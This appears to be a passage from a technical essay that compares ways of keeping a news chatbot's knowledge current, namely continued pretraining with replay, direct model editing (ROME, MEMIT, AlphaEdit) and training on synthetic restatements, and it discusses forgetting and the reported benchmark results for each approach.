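A useful control would be to train the same model twice on the same new pages, in a different order, and count the answers that flip between the two copies. If more answers than that flip between the original model and the updated one, the excess would be better evidence of forgetting. The distinction hardly matters to users, because either way the chatbot now gives a wrong answer to a question it answered correctly last week, even though the release notes would report improved accuracy.

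### How much of the gain is new knowledge?

*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel et al.) makes two claims in its subtitle, "Knowledge Updates Without Catastrophic Forgetting", and both need qualifying.

The lack of forgetting depends on the data. In each snapshot, 60–70% of the addresses are repeat visits, so the "new" pages contain a lot of old material and the model gets accidental replay. Öncel and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that real web updates always look this way and that removing the repeats makes the data worse. That's a fair defence for a developer who updates from general crawls, but a developer who trained each night on that day's news and X posts would get much less accidental replay and would need to add old text on purpose.

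As for new knowledge, several results suggest that the models improved for other reasons as well:

- In the item-by-item count, OLMo2-7B gained 16.7 points on true/false questions about old events and 12.2 on new ones. If the update mainly taught it recent news, the new questions should have gained more. (The paper's own accuracy table gives about 7 and 9 points instead, and the two ought to agree, so the exact figures are uncertain. For OLMo2-1B the two do agree, and the old questions gained more in both.)
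- The models also improved on events that happened after the last training page. On these, which no page in the training data could have reported, Macro-F1 rose by 0.028 on average.
- In a separate experiment, Llama-3.2-3B read the new pages in three six-month batches. After the first batch, which ended in mid-2024, its score on events from the first half of 2025 had already risen from 0.507 to 0.566. Reading the remaining pages, including those from 2025, took it only to 0.589.
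- Some of the Macro-F1 gain is just less lopsided answering. On new true/false questions Gemma went from 0.49 to 0.60, while its accuracy went from 56% to 60%.

The average gain on new events was 0.043, compared with 0.028 on events the models couldn't have read about. The difference, 0.015, is a rough estimate of the gain from reading about the new events. Subtracting the gain on old events (0.027) instead gives almost the same result, 0.016. So perhaps a third of the improvement on new events comes from having read about them.

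That may be too pessimistic. An update is supposed to provide background knowledge, and a model that learned who took office in January will do better on a question about that person in August. The updated models' advantage also grew steadily for more recent events, as one would expect if they were learning something about the period. The multiple-choice results look better than the true/false ones. By the item-by-item count, the six models gained an average of 4.1 points on multiple-choice questions about new events and 0.5 on those about old ones. The accuracy table shows a smaller gap in the same direction, roughly 2 points against 1.

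Öncel and colleagues also wrote questions from articles that were definitely in the training data, to check that the models hadn't merely memorised pages. The gains were about the same as on Daily Oracle, where the training data contained the source article for around 1% of questions. This is evidence against memorisation, as they argue. But it's also discouraging for a chatbot that is supposed to know yesterday's news, because having the right article in the training data apparently gave a model little extra help with questions about that article.

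The final scores are low in absolute terms, and none of the updated models comes close to answering questions about new events reliably. OLMo2-7B went from 50% to 53% on such questions, which had four options each. Grok 4 with search got 95% on the BBC questions described earlier, which had five. Grok is a far stronger model and Daily Oracle is a harder test (scores on it decline after a model's cutoff even when the model can retrieve articles), so the gap is weak evidence about how the two methods compare in general.

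Öncel and colleagues also did not test whether an updated model still refuses harmful requests. Their tests covered factual questions and standard benchmarks. The phrase "without catastrophic forgetting" in their title therefore applies to the third of the five requirements, keeping old knowledge, but most of the fourth, keeping trained behaviour, remains untested.

### More than a hundred updates in a row

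A chatbot would need repeated updates to stay current. In the three-batch experiment, Llama-3.2-3B performed about as well as it would have after a single large update, and its score on events before 2024 went from 0.536 to 0.535. These results may not hold over a longer series of updates.

Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) at Apple and the University of Washington ran a much longer experiment in *TiC-LM*. They arranged Common Crawl into 114 monthly sets, from May 2013 to July 2024, trained a model of 1 or 3 billion parameters on the first set, and then updated it on each later set in turn. Each update in the larger runs used about 2.9 billion tokens.

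They compared two main rules for replay. At month $t$, a share $\alpha_t$ of the tokens comes from the new month, and the earlier months split the rest equally. With $\alpha_t = 1/t$, every month seen so far gets the same share, so by month 100 only 1% of the training text is new. With $\alpha_t = 1/2$, half the text is always new, and at month 100 each earlier month gets about 0.5%.

The results are given as perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens, so lower is better. The table converts the main results for the 3-billion-parameter model into percentages above or below the perplexity of a reference model trained on all the months together.

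| Method | Newest month | Earlier months |
|---|---|---|
| No replay | −1.1% | +8.5% |
| Replay, equal share for every month | +4.5% | +0.1% |
| Replay, half new text | +0.7% | +0.7% |
| Replay, half new text, with learning-rate peaks that shrink over time | +1.6% | −0.2% |
| Retraining from scratch about every two years | +3.8% | −0.3% |

Without replay of older data, the model did very well on each new month but got steadily worse on earlier ones. Training on an equal mix of old and new data prevented most of that decline, with slightly worse results on the newest month. Two methods that penalise changes to the model were much less effective at preventing forgetting. One keeps the model's outputs close to the previous version's, and the other protects weights that mattered for earlier months.

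Li and colleagues found that the peak learning rate for the updates should be at least 30 times lower than in the original pretraining. Ibrahim and colleagues had advised raising it back to about the original level, probably because their updates were much larger and less frequent than monthly ones. The damage from a bad setting also took time to appear. On the first ten months, which Li and colleagues used for tuning, the best rate without replay made results on earlier months 0.2% worse. Over the full series of a smaller run, the same setting made them 7.5% worse. A company that tested its procedure on only ten updates could easily miss the problem of forgetting.

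### The saving against retraining from scratch

*TiC-LM* bases its main claim on the last two rows of the table. Retraining seven times, about every two years, used 1.16 trillion tokens. Monthly updates used 440 billion, or 2.6 times fewer, and did about as well on old months and better on new ones. The advantage on new months isn't surprising, since a model retrained every two years is often a year or more out of date.

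The saving would be much larger compared with monthly retraining, which is the relevant comparison for Musk's plan to release a completely new model each month. Under the same rules for how much text each model reads, training from scratch every month would take roughly 18.8 trillion tokens, about 43 times as many as the updates. However, when Li and colleagues gave an updated model and a retrained one the same number of tokens, the retrained one was somewhat better.

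All 113 updates together took only about 4,500 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, or under 40 minutes for each monthly update on the 64 chips used. If computing time grows in proportion to the number of weights, the same update to a model with 1.5 trillion weights would take about 20,000 chip-hours, or two hours on 10,000 chips. This is a crude extrapolation, and large models often use only some of their weights for each token, which would reduce that time. Still, it suggests that the training run itself is not the main obstacle for a company of SpaceXSI's size.

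The models still forgot some older knowledge. Without replaying older pages, they improved on the documentation for NumPy, a long-established programming library, until about 2016 and then gradually got worse, because most of the useful pages were in early crawls. Replay helped, and retraining from scratch worked better still. But replay hurt performance on PyTorch, a newer library, because it filled the training data with pages from before PyTorch existed. Results for answers on the programming site Stack Overflow, another fast-changing subject, were similar to those for PyTorch, while results for mathematics were similar to those for NumPy. So no single share of old text is right for every subject, and a news chatbot has to cover both fast-changing subjects, such as last night's vote count, and slow-changing ones, such as the rules of the electoral system.

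General facts held up better. On passages from Wikipedia, models without replay did about as well as those with it, and they often scored highest on a given month's facts after training on crawls from years later. Web pages keep repeating well-known facts, so a fact that a model has partly lost will probably appear again in later training data, unlike a county court ruling that appeared in a single report.

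These results all concern how well base models predict text. Li and colleagues also built a set of factual questions, but their models scored so low on it that the trends were mostly noise. They didn't turn any of the models into an assistant.

### Why the update goes before post-training

A developer updating an assistant like Grok can either train the finished assistant on new pages or train its base model on them and then repeat the post-training.

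Updating the finished assistant is quicker but tends to damage it. *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2024) tests this on the base and assistant versions of Llama 3 8B. After training on 1 billion new tokens, a sixth of the smaller slice that Öncel and colleagues used, the assistant lost up to 10 points on a test of following instructions and 3 points on average over all tests. The base model lost little of this ability because it had little to begin with. *IKnow* (2025) describes the same problem and tries to reduce it by presenting the new documents as instructions and responses. The damage probably occurs because web pages contain few examples of an assistant following instructions, so the new training does little to preserve that behaviour.

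Öncel and colleagues therefore recommend updating the base model before post-training, and they tested whether the gains survive that later training. They put the original and updated versions of two models through identical supervised fine-tuning and then identical direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely.

The updated OLMo2-7B kept its advantage after fine-tuning, answering 57% of the true/false questions on new events correctly, compared with 52% for the version without the update. After DPO, the scores were 59% and 52%. On multiple choice, the updated version was ahead by one or two points.

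The paper states that the same pattern holds for Llama-3.1-8B, but the results in its table are weaker. After fine-tuning, the version without the update had a Macro-F1 of 0.52 on new true/false questions. Three updated versions, trained with different learning rates or amounts of data, scored 0.43, 0.47 and 0.51. On multiple choice, they beat the version without the update by 0.01 to 0.10. Averaged over both formats, one of the three was clearly ahead, one was level and one was behind. Adding DPO usually lowered the updated versions' scores slightly. Two models are too few to tell whether OLMo2 or Llama is typical.

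Some evidence also supports a different order. *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners* (2024) found that models absorbed more from new documents if they had first trained on questions and answers, presumably because they had already learned how people would later ask for the facts. The experiments used Wikipedia articles and measured factual recall, so they don't show that an assistant would keep its other behaviour. A developer could perhaps combine the two orders by training the base model on some questions and answers, then on the new documents, and then doing the full post-training.

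Post-training makes frequent updates expensive. It changes the weights of one particular base model, so it has to be repeated whenever that model is updated. Twelve updates a year would mean twelve rounds of post-training, and for Grok each would include reinforcement learning as well as fine-tuning. The company would also have to repeat its safety tests, because each round produces a new assistant whose refusals and tone may differ a little from the last one's. Researchers have proposed ways to transfer or restore an assistant's behaviour without the full process. Unless the company used one of these, the two hours of training on new pages would be a minor part of the work.

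## Editing one fact directly in the weights

Model editing changes a fact the developer chooses, whereas the facts a model learns from continued pretraining depend on what the new pages happen to repeat. The developer starts with one fact, for example that Lee has replaced Ortiz as president, finds the weights that produce the old answer, and calculates a change that makes them produce the new one. This works on a finished assistant, so in principle the company wouldn't have to repeat post-training after every update. Editing a single fact works reasonably well, but editing the same model thousands of times usually damages it, and a change of government requires far more than one edit.

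### Where a model looks up a fact

Most later work builds on ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first had to find which part of the model to change.

Researchers gave GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and ran each one three times. In the first run, they recorded the model's internal activations. In the second, they added random noise to the subject's name, which often stopped the model from answering "Seattle". In the third, they kept the noise but restored one recorded activation to see whether that alone brought the answer back.

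Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Feed-forward layers contributed much more at this position than attention did. ROME therefore edits one feed-forward layer in the middle of the model.

### The formula for one edit

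A feed-forward layer contains two matrices (grids of weights). The first produces a list of numbers called the key, and the second multiplies the key to produce another list called the value. ROME treats the second matrix as a table that returns a value for each key.

To find the key for a subject, ROME puts the subject's name after various short random texts and averages the activations at its last token. It then searches for a value that would make the model give the new answer. A KL penalty in this search keeps the model's predictions for "[subject] is a" close to the original ones, so that the Space Needle remains a tower when it moves to Paris. Only then does ROME change the matrix:

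$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

- $W$ is the original matrix and $\hat{W}$ the edited one.
- $k_*$ is the subject's key and $v_*$ the value it should return.
- $Wk_*$ is the value it returns now, so $v_* - Wk_*$ is the intended change.
- $C$ is a covariance matrix, estimated from Wikipedia text, that measures how strongly ordinary keys use each direction.
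- $\Lambda$ is the intended change, scaled so that $\hat{W}k_*$ equals $v_*$ exactly.
- The symbol $\top$ turns a column of numbers into a row.

### A layer with two dimensions

Suppose keys and values have only two numbers each. The first number in a value is support for the answer "Lee", and the second is support for "Ortiz". The key for the presidency is (1, 0), and the key for the 2022 election, which Ortiz won, is (0.8, 0.6). Both keys have length 1, and for both keys the original matrix returns (0, 1), which means Ortiz.

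The edit should make the presidency return (1, 0), so the intended change is (1, −1). If $C$ is the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike, the formula gives

$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 1 & \tfrac{1}{3}\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1\\ -1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & \tfrac{1}{3}\end{pmatrix}$$

| Subject | Key | Value before | Value after |
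|---|---|---|---|
| The presidency | (1, 0) | (0, 1), Ortiz | (1, 0), Lee |
| The 2022 election | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1), Ortiz | (0.8, 0.2), Lee |
| The Ortiz family bakery | (0, 1) | (0, 0.33), Ortiz | (0, 0.33), Ortiz |

The edit works, but the model now also names Lee as the winner in 2022. The dot product of the two election keys is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8, so the second value moved by 0.8 of the intended change. The bakery's key has a dot product of 0 with the edited key, so its value stays the same. An edit changes other subjects' values in proportion to how much their keys overlap with the edited one. Real keys have thousands of numbers, which makes it easier for unrelated subjects to have little overlap, but related subjects probably overlap more.

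A realistic $C$ reduces the problem. If the key for the 2022 election, $k$, appeared often in the Wikipedia sample, say $C = I + 9kk^\top$, the value for that key would move by only 0.19 of the intended change. Subjects that rarely appear in the sample, such as a county court, would be less protected.

### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME edits one fact at a time. To edit thousands together, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) developed MEMIT, described in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. It collects the keys of all the new facts in a matrix $K_1$ and the intended changes in a matrix $R$, and calculates one update for a layer:

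$$\Delta = RK_1^\top\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

Here $C_0$ stands for the keys of older facts, again estimated from a sample. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out that ROME requires the edited key to return the new value exactly, whereas MEMIT minimises the total squared error, so it can compromise between new and old facts.

MEMIT also spreads each change over several layers. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, it edits layers 3 to 8 in order. Layer 3 makes a sixth of the intended change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 makes the rest. After Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 facts in one batch, GPT-J got 96.7% of them right, and 89.7% when they reworded the prompts. Its accuracy on unrelated facts barely changed, from 27.0% to 26.6%. After 10,000 ROME edits in a row, it got only 21.0% of the new facts and 0.9% of the unrelated ones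 right.

A news service would need edits every day, and repeated MEMIT updates also damage the model. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent this with *AlphaEdit*, which takes the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, finds the directions in which those keys have almost no strength, and projects each update onto those directions. Multiplying the projected update by any of the old keys gives almost zero, so the layer still returns nearly the same values for them. A further term discourages changes to facts from earlier edits.

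In the two-dimensional example, protecting the 2022 election means replacing the row (1, 0) in the update with (1, −1.33). The presidency still changes to Lee, and the 2022 election stays with Ortiz because 0.8 × 1 − 0.6 × 1.33 = 0. But the output for the bakery, which the first edit left alone, now moves by 1.33 times the intended change in the opposite direction. This is harmless here because it only adds support for Ortiz. Protecting the bakery as well would make the edit impossible, because no direction would be left free. A real layer has far more free directions, but still a limited number.

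After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit made the new answer more probable than the old one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. However, its score on neighbouring facts that should not have changed fell from 89% to 68%. The mathematical guarantee applies to the keys in the sample and evidently did not fully cover these test facts.

### Letting the edited model finish its answer

Many of the high scores depend on a lenient test. Researchers often used teacher forcing, in which the testing software gives the model the correct earlier words of the answer as it predicts each next word. A model that gets the first word wrong can still score on the second. Researchers also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer.

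In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested edited models without the aids used in earlier tests. They edited models to correct questions the models had previously got wrong, let them answer freely, and had another model grade the answers. On Llama 2 7B, the average success rate across six methods was 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. Two methods that did very badly pulled the average down, while single edits with ROME succeeded 58.5% of the time.

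Much of the drop came from text the model added after the right answer. With ROME on Llama 3 8B, 95.4% of answers were correct when the researchers cut them off at the expected length, but only 47.8% were correct when the model generated text until it stopped on its own, which is what a chatbot's users would see. One edited model correctly began "April 1st" but then continued "ends at noon on April 2nd".

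After 1,000 edits in a row, average success fell to about 10%, and ROME and MEMIT scored close to zero. A constrained form of ordinary fine-tuning did best on the new facts, at 40.5%, but afterwards the models answered at most a fifth of the unrelated questions correctly.

*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) raises a more basic doubt about what an edit teaches. In its example, researchers edit a model with either "XX is YY" or "XX is not YY", then ask it to complete either "XX is" or "XX is not". The model tends to answer "YY" in all four cases, so the edit has apparently linked two names without storing the meaning of the sentence. This would be a serious fault in a news chatbot, because an edit based on an article reporting that Ortiz did not win could make the model more likely to name Ortiz as the winner.

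### Half a million changes from Wikidata

Most editing benchmarks use artificial facts, but Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) used real ones in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*. They compared successive copies of Wikidata, a public database of facts, from February to July 2024 and turned the additions and changes into 506,035 question-answer pairs. This benchmark, WikiBigEdit, has eight time steps, which the researchers applied in sequence to five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

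ROME and MEMIT collapsed within the first few hundred updates. WISE, which keeps its edits in a separate copy of some weights, lasted longer, but within 10,000 updates its accuracy had returned to roughly the unedited model's level.

Two much simpler approaches did better. The first trained a small LoRA adapter on each batch of questions and answers, and it worked well for about 100,000 updates before forgetting became a serious problem. The second also blended the old and new adapter weights after each step. It learned more slowly but kept working over the whole series.

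The second was retrieval, which beat every other method by a wide margin. The software stored the questions and answers and put the two closest matches in the context. Accuracy was nearly perfect on the stored questions, because the answers were there to look up. It was 79% on reworded questions and 66% on questions in the style of a pirate, a detective or another character. Answering took at most twice as long.

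Retrieval did poorly on questions that combined two new facts, such as who makes the product that podcasts are named after. It found both facts only 10% of the time, probably because the question doesn't mention the iPod, and even with both facts in the context, the models usually failed to combine them. Grok can search in several rounds, so unlike this simple version, it could find the iPod first and then Apple. None of the methods that changed weights solved the problem either, and the adapter's score on these questions eventually fell to the original model's level or below.

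WikiBigEdit is also an easier test of editing than news would be. Thede and colleagues discarded facts with more than one correct answer and names longer than five words. Many of the remaining changes concern the distant past, such as the doctoral advisor of Omar Khayyám.

### Newer tests of long editing runs

The broadest 2026 comparison is also unfavourable to editing. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested single edits and long series of edits, on both simple facts and whole events. A simple retrieval system did better than every weight-editing method in every condition, and the edits consistently damaged the models' core abilities.

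They also offer an explanation. A layer's outputs vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. If an edit shifts the output by $c_k$ in direction $k$, its size relative to normal variation is

$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

where $n$ is the number of samples and $\sigma_k$ is the strength of that direction across them. In layer 30 of Llama 3.1 8B, the strongest direction is more than 100 million times stronger than the weakest, so a shift that is negligible in one can overwhelm the other. This doesn't prove that the model loses anything useful, since weak directions may carry little information, and Ren and colleagues don't claim that they do. The evidence of harm comes from the tests.

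Suresh and Hariharan (2026) repeated the AlphaEdit experiments in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* and confirmed the main scores at 2,000 edits. At 5,000 edits, however, all four models preferred the new answer to the old one only about half the time. GPT-J returned to 98% by 10,000 edits, which is hard to explain if the free directions had run out, and Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real. Other losses look more persistent. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 by 10,000 edits. Its score on a test of when to refuse and when to answer also dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits, so editing a finished assistant doesn't reliably preserve its trained behaviour.

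The method also failed on two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma 2, probably because their layers are built differently. A developer couldn't assume it would work on Grok.

WikiBigEdit contains about 122,000 changes for April 2024, or about 4,000 a day. A model edited with every change would reach 5,000 edits in about 30 hours.

More favourable results suggest some of the damage is avoidable. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) reports that editing 10,000 facts in one batch still works where most step-by-step methods fail, and presents a step-by-step method that produces exactly the same result as one large batch. This would stop errors from building up between updates, but the result can't be better than a batch edit. When Yang and colleagues let models answer freely, less than 30% of 1,000 edits succeeded even in their best batch setting.

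*UltraEdit* (2025) claims stable performance after 2 million edits. However, the researchers did not have a model judge written answers at that scale, so the claim is based on the kind of score that has been misleading before.

In *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates*, Nguyen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) instead train a LoRA adapter to prefer the new answer over the old one, and to keep that preference when later updates shift the weights. On a 4-billion-parameter model, their method scored about 10 percentage points higher than MEMIT on reworded questions. But when they revised the same facts repeatedly, as a newsroom does during a vote count, the model still lost 27% of its unrelated knowledge, the lowest rate among the methods they compared.

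### An election is more than one edit

These methods store a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the country", "has as president" and "Lee". As in ordinary training, learning a fact in one direction doesn't automatically teach the reverse, and the MEMIT paper treats the two as separate edits. After a change of government, a developer would need to edit both directions for the president, the governing party and every minister, and also update the facts about Ortiz, who is now a former president. Someone has to list all these changes, and any old facts they miss will contradict the new ones.

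Many of the edits would also concern the same subject. MEMIT calculates the key from the subject's name alone, so ten facts about one country share one key. Its formula would then produce the average of the ten intended values, so each fact would get only about a tenth of the change it needs, unless the changes happen to point the same way. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) proposes a method designed for several edits to one subject. In the paper's test of consecutive edits on Llama 3.1 8B, the method's overall score still fell from 67% after 20 edits to 59% after 40.

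Some news doesn't fit the format, such as "The court suspended the count in two counties until Friday", which has several participants, a place and a time limit. Ren and colleagues represent such events as lists of prompts and answers, but somebody has to write each list, and the model learns the individual answers rather than the report that connects them. Training on many differently worded accounts of an event is a more natural way to teach it. MEMIT also excludes conflicting requests, so it can't store two different winners for one election while both candidates claim victory.

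Timing complicates even a simple edit. If Lee won the presidential election yesterday but takes office in January, changing the president to Lee today makes the model wrong until January. A chatbot that reads the article can give both the election date and the date Lee takes office.

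## Teaching facts through many restatements

A model can often recite a new fact without being able to use it. After training on "Lee won the presidential election", it may complete that sentence correctly and still not mention Lee when a user asks who will appoint the next finance minister. Training on many differently worded versions of the fact, which a language model can write, narrows this gap considerably. This takes a lot of compute, because each article turns into hundreds of times as much text. It also doesn't prevent the model from forgetting facts it learned earlier. In a 2026 test that added twenty facts one after another, the model correctly answered fewer than half of the questions about the earlier ones.

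### Facts that work in one direction

In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, an older OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model could then name the person from a description like this one 96.7% of the time, but could give the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the training facts put the name first, it was right 50.0% of the time in the trained direction and 0.0% in reverse.

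The model was trained on each fact in 30 different wordings, but all 30 put the name and description in the same order. Making the dataset more than ten times larger didn't help either. The cause is probably next-word prediction. Training on the example sentence makes "Hawthorne" more probable after the description, but doesn't train the model to produce the description after "Hawthorne".

A similar pattern appears with real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows the order in which GPT-4's training data gave the names. Models can answer in either direction when the fact is in their context, as it is when a chatbot has just retrieved an article that states it.

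Later work found that the curse depends on the training method. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which learned partly by filling in blanks, reached about 80% accuracy on one reversal task, compared with 0% for Llama. A modified form of fine-tuning raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards with names kept intact, and got far better results on reversed questions. For news, a developer could more simply state each fact in both orders in the training text.

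### Twenty invented facts in a row

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) measured how well a model uses a new fact and how long it retains it. They taught Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, invented facts one at a time. One was that Zorvathine, an imaginary metal, melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, they trained a new LoRA adapter and merged it into the weights before starting on the next fact.

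One experiment compared two kinds of training text. The first was a single sentence stating a fact, repeated in two formats. The second was a set of 24 varied examples: rewordings of the fact, questions and answers about it, descriptions of a consequence, and contrasts with the usual rule.

The test questions didn't appear in the training text. Some asked only for the fact. Others required the model to apply the fact (how would you turn solid Zorvathine into a liquid?) or combine it with existing knowledge (would a Zorvathine container stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen?). The rest asked how the invented fact differed from what one would normally expect.

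The researchers graded the answers in two ways. Strict grading requires the conclusion that the question asked for. Lenient grading also accepts an answer that states the relevant fact without drawing the conclusion. If the model answers the container question with "Zorvathine melts below −10 °C", it passes only the lenient test. The difference between the two scores shows how often a model can state a fact but not use it.

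After a single update with the repeated sentence, the lenient score was 26–28 points higher than the strict score. With varied examples, the difference was 3–4 points. Repeating the sentence for eight times as many training steps didn't reliably improve the model's use of the fact. Training on 24 varied prompts that only restated the fact or asked for it, with no worked applications, still cut the difference from 27.4 points to 5.4. A developer therefore wouldn't have to anticipate every use of a news story.

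After teaching the twentieth fact, the researchers tested the models on the first nineteen. Under strict grading, and excluding questions about how a fact differs from expectation, the model trained with repeated sentences got 1% right and the one trained with varied examples got 46%. With a second set of facts the scores were 2.9% and 36.8%, so the advantage held, but the exact scores depend on the facts.

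Context distillation, where only the teacher has the fact in its context, did worse than direct training on varied examples. It retained 13% when the student trained on the teacher's answers. When the student trained on its own answers, guided by the teacher's probabilities, it retained 27% or 31%, depending on how mismatch was measured.

### Later training decides what survives

O'Neill and colleagues tested whether a model remembers a fact for longer when it has learned the fact well. They taught a model one original fact followed by ten others, and varied the training text for the original fact and the later facts separately. They repeated this with 24 original facts. The table gives strict accuracy on the original fact after the model was taught the other ten.

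| How the model learned the original fact | Ten later facts as repeated sentences | Ten later facts as varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sentence | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Changing the later training text raised accuracy by an average of 37.6 points, while changing the original text made no clear difference. For a chatbot updated daily, this suggests that a few badly prepared batches could leave the model unable to answer questions about months of earlier news, even if the developer had prepared that news carefully.

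The model also seems to have kept some record of the facts it lost. For each fact, the researchers tracked the log-probability of one standard sentence stating it. In the runs with repeated sentences, there were 54 cases in which the model failed every question about a fact, yet the standard sentence kept a median of 69% of its original gain in log-probability. Of the 327 wrong answers in these cases, 225 contained material from a fact the model had learned later, so later facts seem to have at least partly interfered with the answers.

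This evidence is indirect. Training on twenty sentences in a similar style might make any sentence in that style more probable, including sentences about facts the model never learned. O'Neill and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has shown that the lost facts can be recovered.

It is also unclear why varied examples cause less forgetting. Training on the repeated sentence changed the weights more in the same number of steps, and larger changes tend to cause more forgetting. If that explains most of the difference, a developer could get some of the benefit from training that changes the weights less. Adding a penalty that keeps each new adapter mathematically separate from earlier ones made little difference (46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without, on questions that required using a fact).

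Even with the better method, teaching through varied examples, the model's average score on a set of 100 questions fell from 81.0% to 62.3% after twenty facts. The questions covered arithmetic, general knowledge and following a format. The web-scale updates described earlier left average benchmark scores almost unchanged. One likely reason for the difference is that each update here trained only on material about a single new fact, with no older text mixed in.

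### Comparing the weights with the prompt

O'Neill and colleagues also gave the original model each fact in its prompt, and it answered 91% of the questions correctly. That score uses lenient grading while the 46% uses strict grading, so the gap between them exaggerates the advantage of putting facts in the prompt over training the model on them.

A fairer comparison uses strict grading and only the questions that required applying a fact or combining it with others. After all twenty updates, the model answered 45.6% of these correctly from its weights. When the researchers put the facts back in the prompt, the same model answered 77.4% correctly, about 32 points more, even though it had already trained on those facts. The updates probably also weakened its ability to use facts in a prompt, because its score on similar questions about other invented facts, supplied in the prompt, fell from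 83.3% to 73.9%.

### Writing the variety automatically

Nobody could write 24 examples by hand for every fact in the day's news. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) automates the work with a method called EntiGraph. A language model lists the people, places and concepts in a document, then takes them two or three at a time and writes about how the document relates them. From an election report, it might write one text about Lee and the electoral commission and another about Ortiz and a disputed county.

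Using the EntiGraph method, GPT-4 expanded 265 articles and short books from about 1.3 million tokens to about 455 million, 350 times as much text. Training Llama 3 8B on this text twice, with 10% older text mixed in, raised its accuracy on four-option questions about the documents from 39.5% to 56.2%, without access to the documents. Training on the original documents alone slightly lowered its accuracy. Training on many paraphrases of them helped, but accuracy rose more slowly than with EntiGraph as the amount of text grew.

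Without EntiGraph training, the model scored 60.4% with retrieval, so EntiGraph delivered 80% of retrieval's improvement. Combining the two gave 62.6%. The 80% figure overstates EntiGraph's success because a small base model makes limited use of a document even when it has one. GPT-4 scored 86% with the right document in its context.

The training took about 41 hours on eight H100 chips, or around 330 GPU-hours. The original text was about as long as 1,300 news articles.

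EntiGraph cannot add information that the documents lack. It can state connections that they only imply, for example by putting "Lee won" together with "the winner appoints the cabinet". Yang, Band and colleagues describe the effect with a simplified model, in which accuracy after $t$ synthetic texts is approximately

$$\mathrm{Acc}(t) \approx p + C\left(1 - \sum_k \mu(k)\,(1-a_k)^t\right)$$

Here $p$ is the share of connections that the documents state directly, and $C$ sets how much the implied ones can add. The implied connections fall into groups. Group $k$ makes up a share $\mu(k)$ of them, and each new text has a probability $a_k$ of stating any given connection in that group. If $a_k$ is 1%, the model has a 63% chance of having seen a given connection after 100 texts and 95% after 300. If it is 0.1%, the chances are 10% and 26%. So accuracy rises quickly with the first texts, but the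 more obscure connections need far more text. With real data, accuracy kept rising up to 455 million tokens, but each further gain required multiplying the amount of text.

### Active Reading

In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) have a model propose several strategies for studying a document, then apply each one to produce training text. The strategies include drawing up a timeline, self-quizzing, and linking a new fact about a person to facts the model has already learned about that person. The researchers, mostly at Meta, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with 3,449 obscure questions whose answers are in Wikipedia.

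| Training text or input | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No further training | 7% |
| The original articles, repeated | 16% |
| Paraphrases | 26% |
| Generated questions and answers | 48% |
| Active Reading | 66% |
| No further training, with the articles in the context | 66% |

Paraphrasing, generated questions and Active Reading each used about 4 billion words of generated text. The generated questions and answers covered slightly more of the test answers than Active Reading did, but the model learned less from them, so coverage doesn't explain why Active Reading works better. Lin and colleagues think the reason is its more varied text.

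It is impressive that Active Reading matched a model with the articles in its context, but that model was again a small base model. A 70-billion-parameter assistant with the articles scored 91%. On questions about company financial reports, which more often need reasoning, Active Reading scored 27% and the small model with the documents scored 44%.

The Wikipedia test is also weaker evidence about news than it seems. Lin and colleagues chose Wikipedia partly because every major model has already seen its contents several times in pretraining. The method may have strengthened facts the model had half learned, which is probably easier than teaching it something that happened last night.

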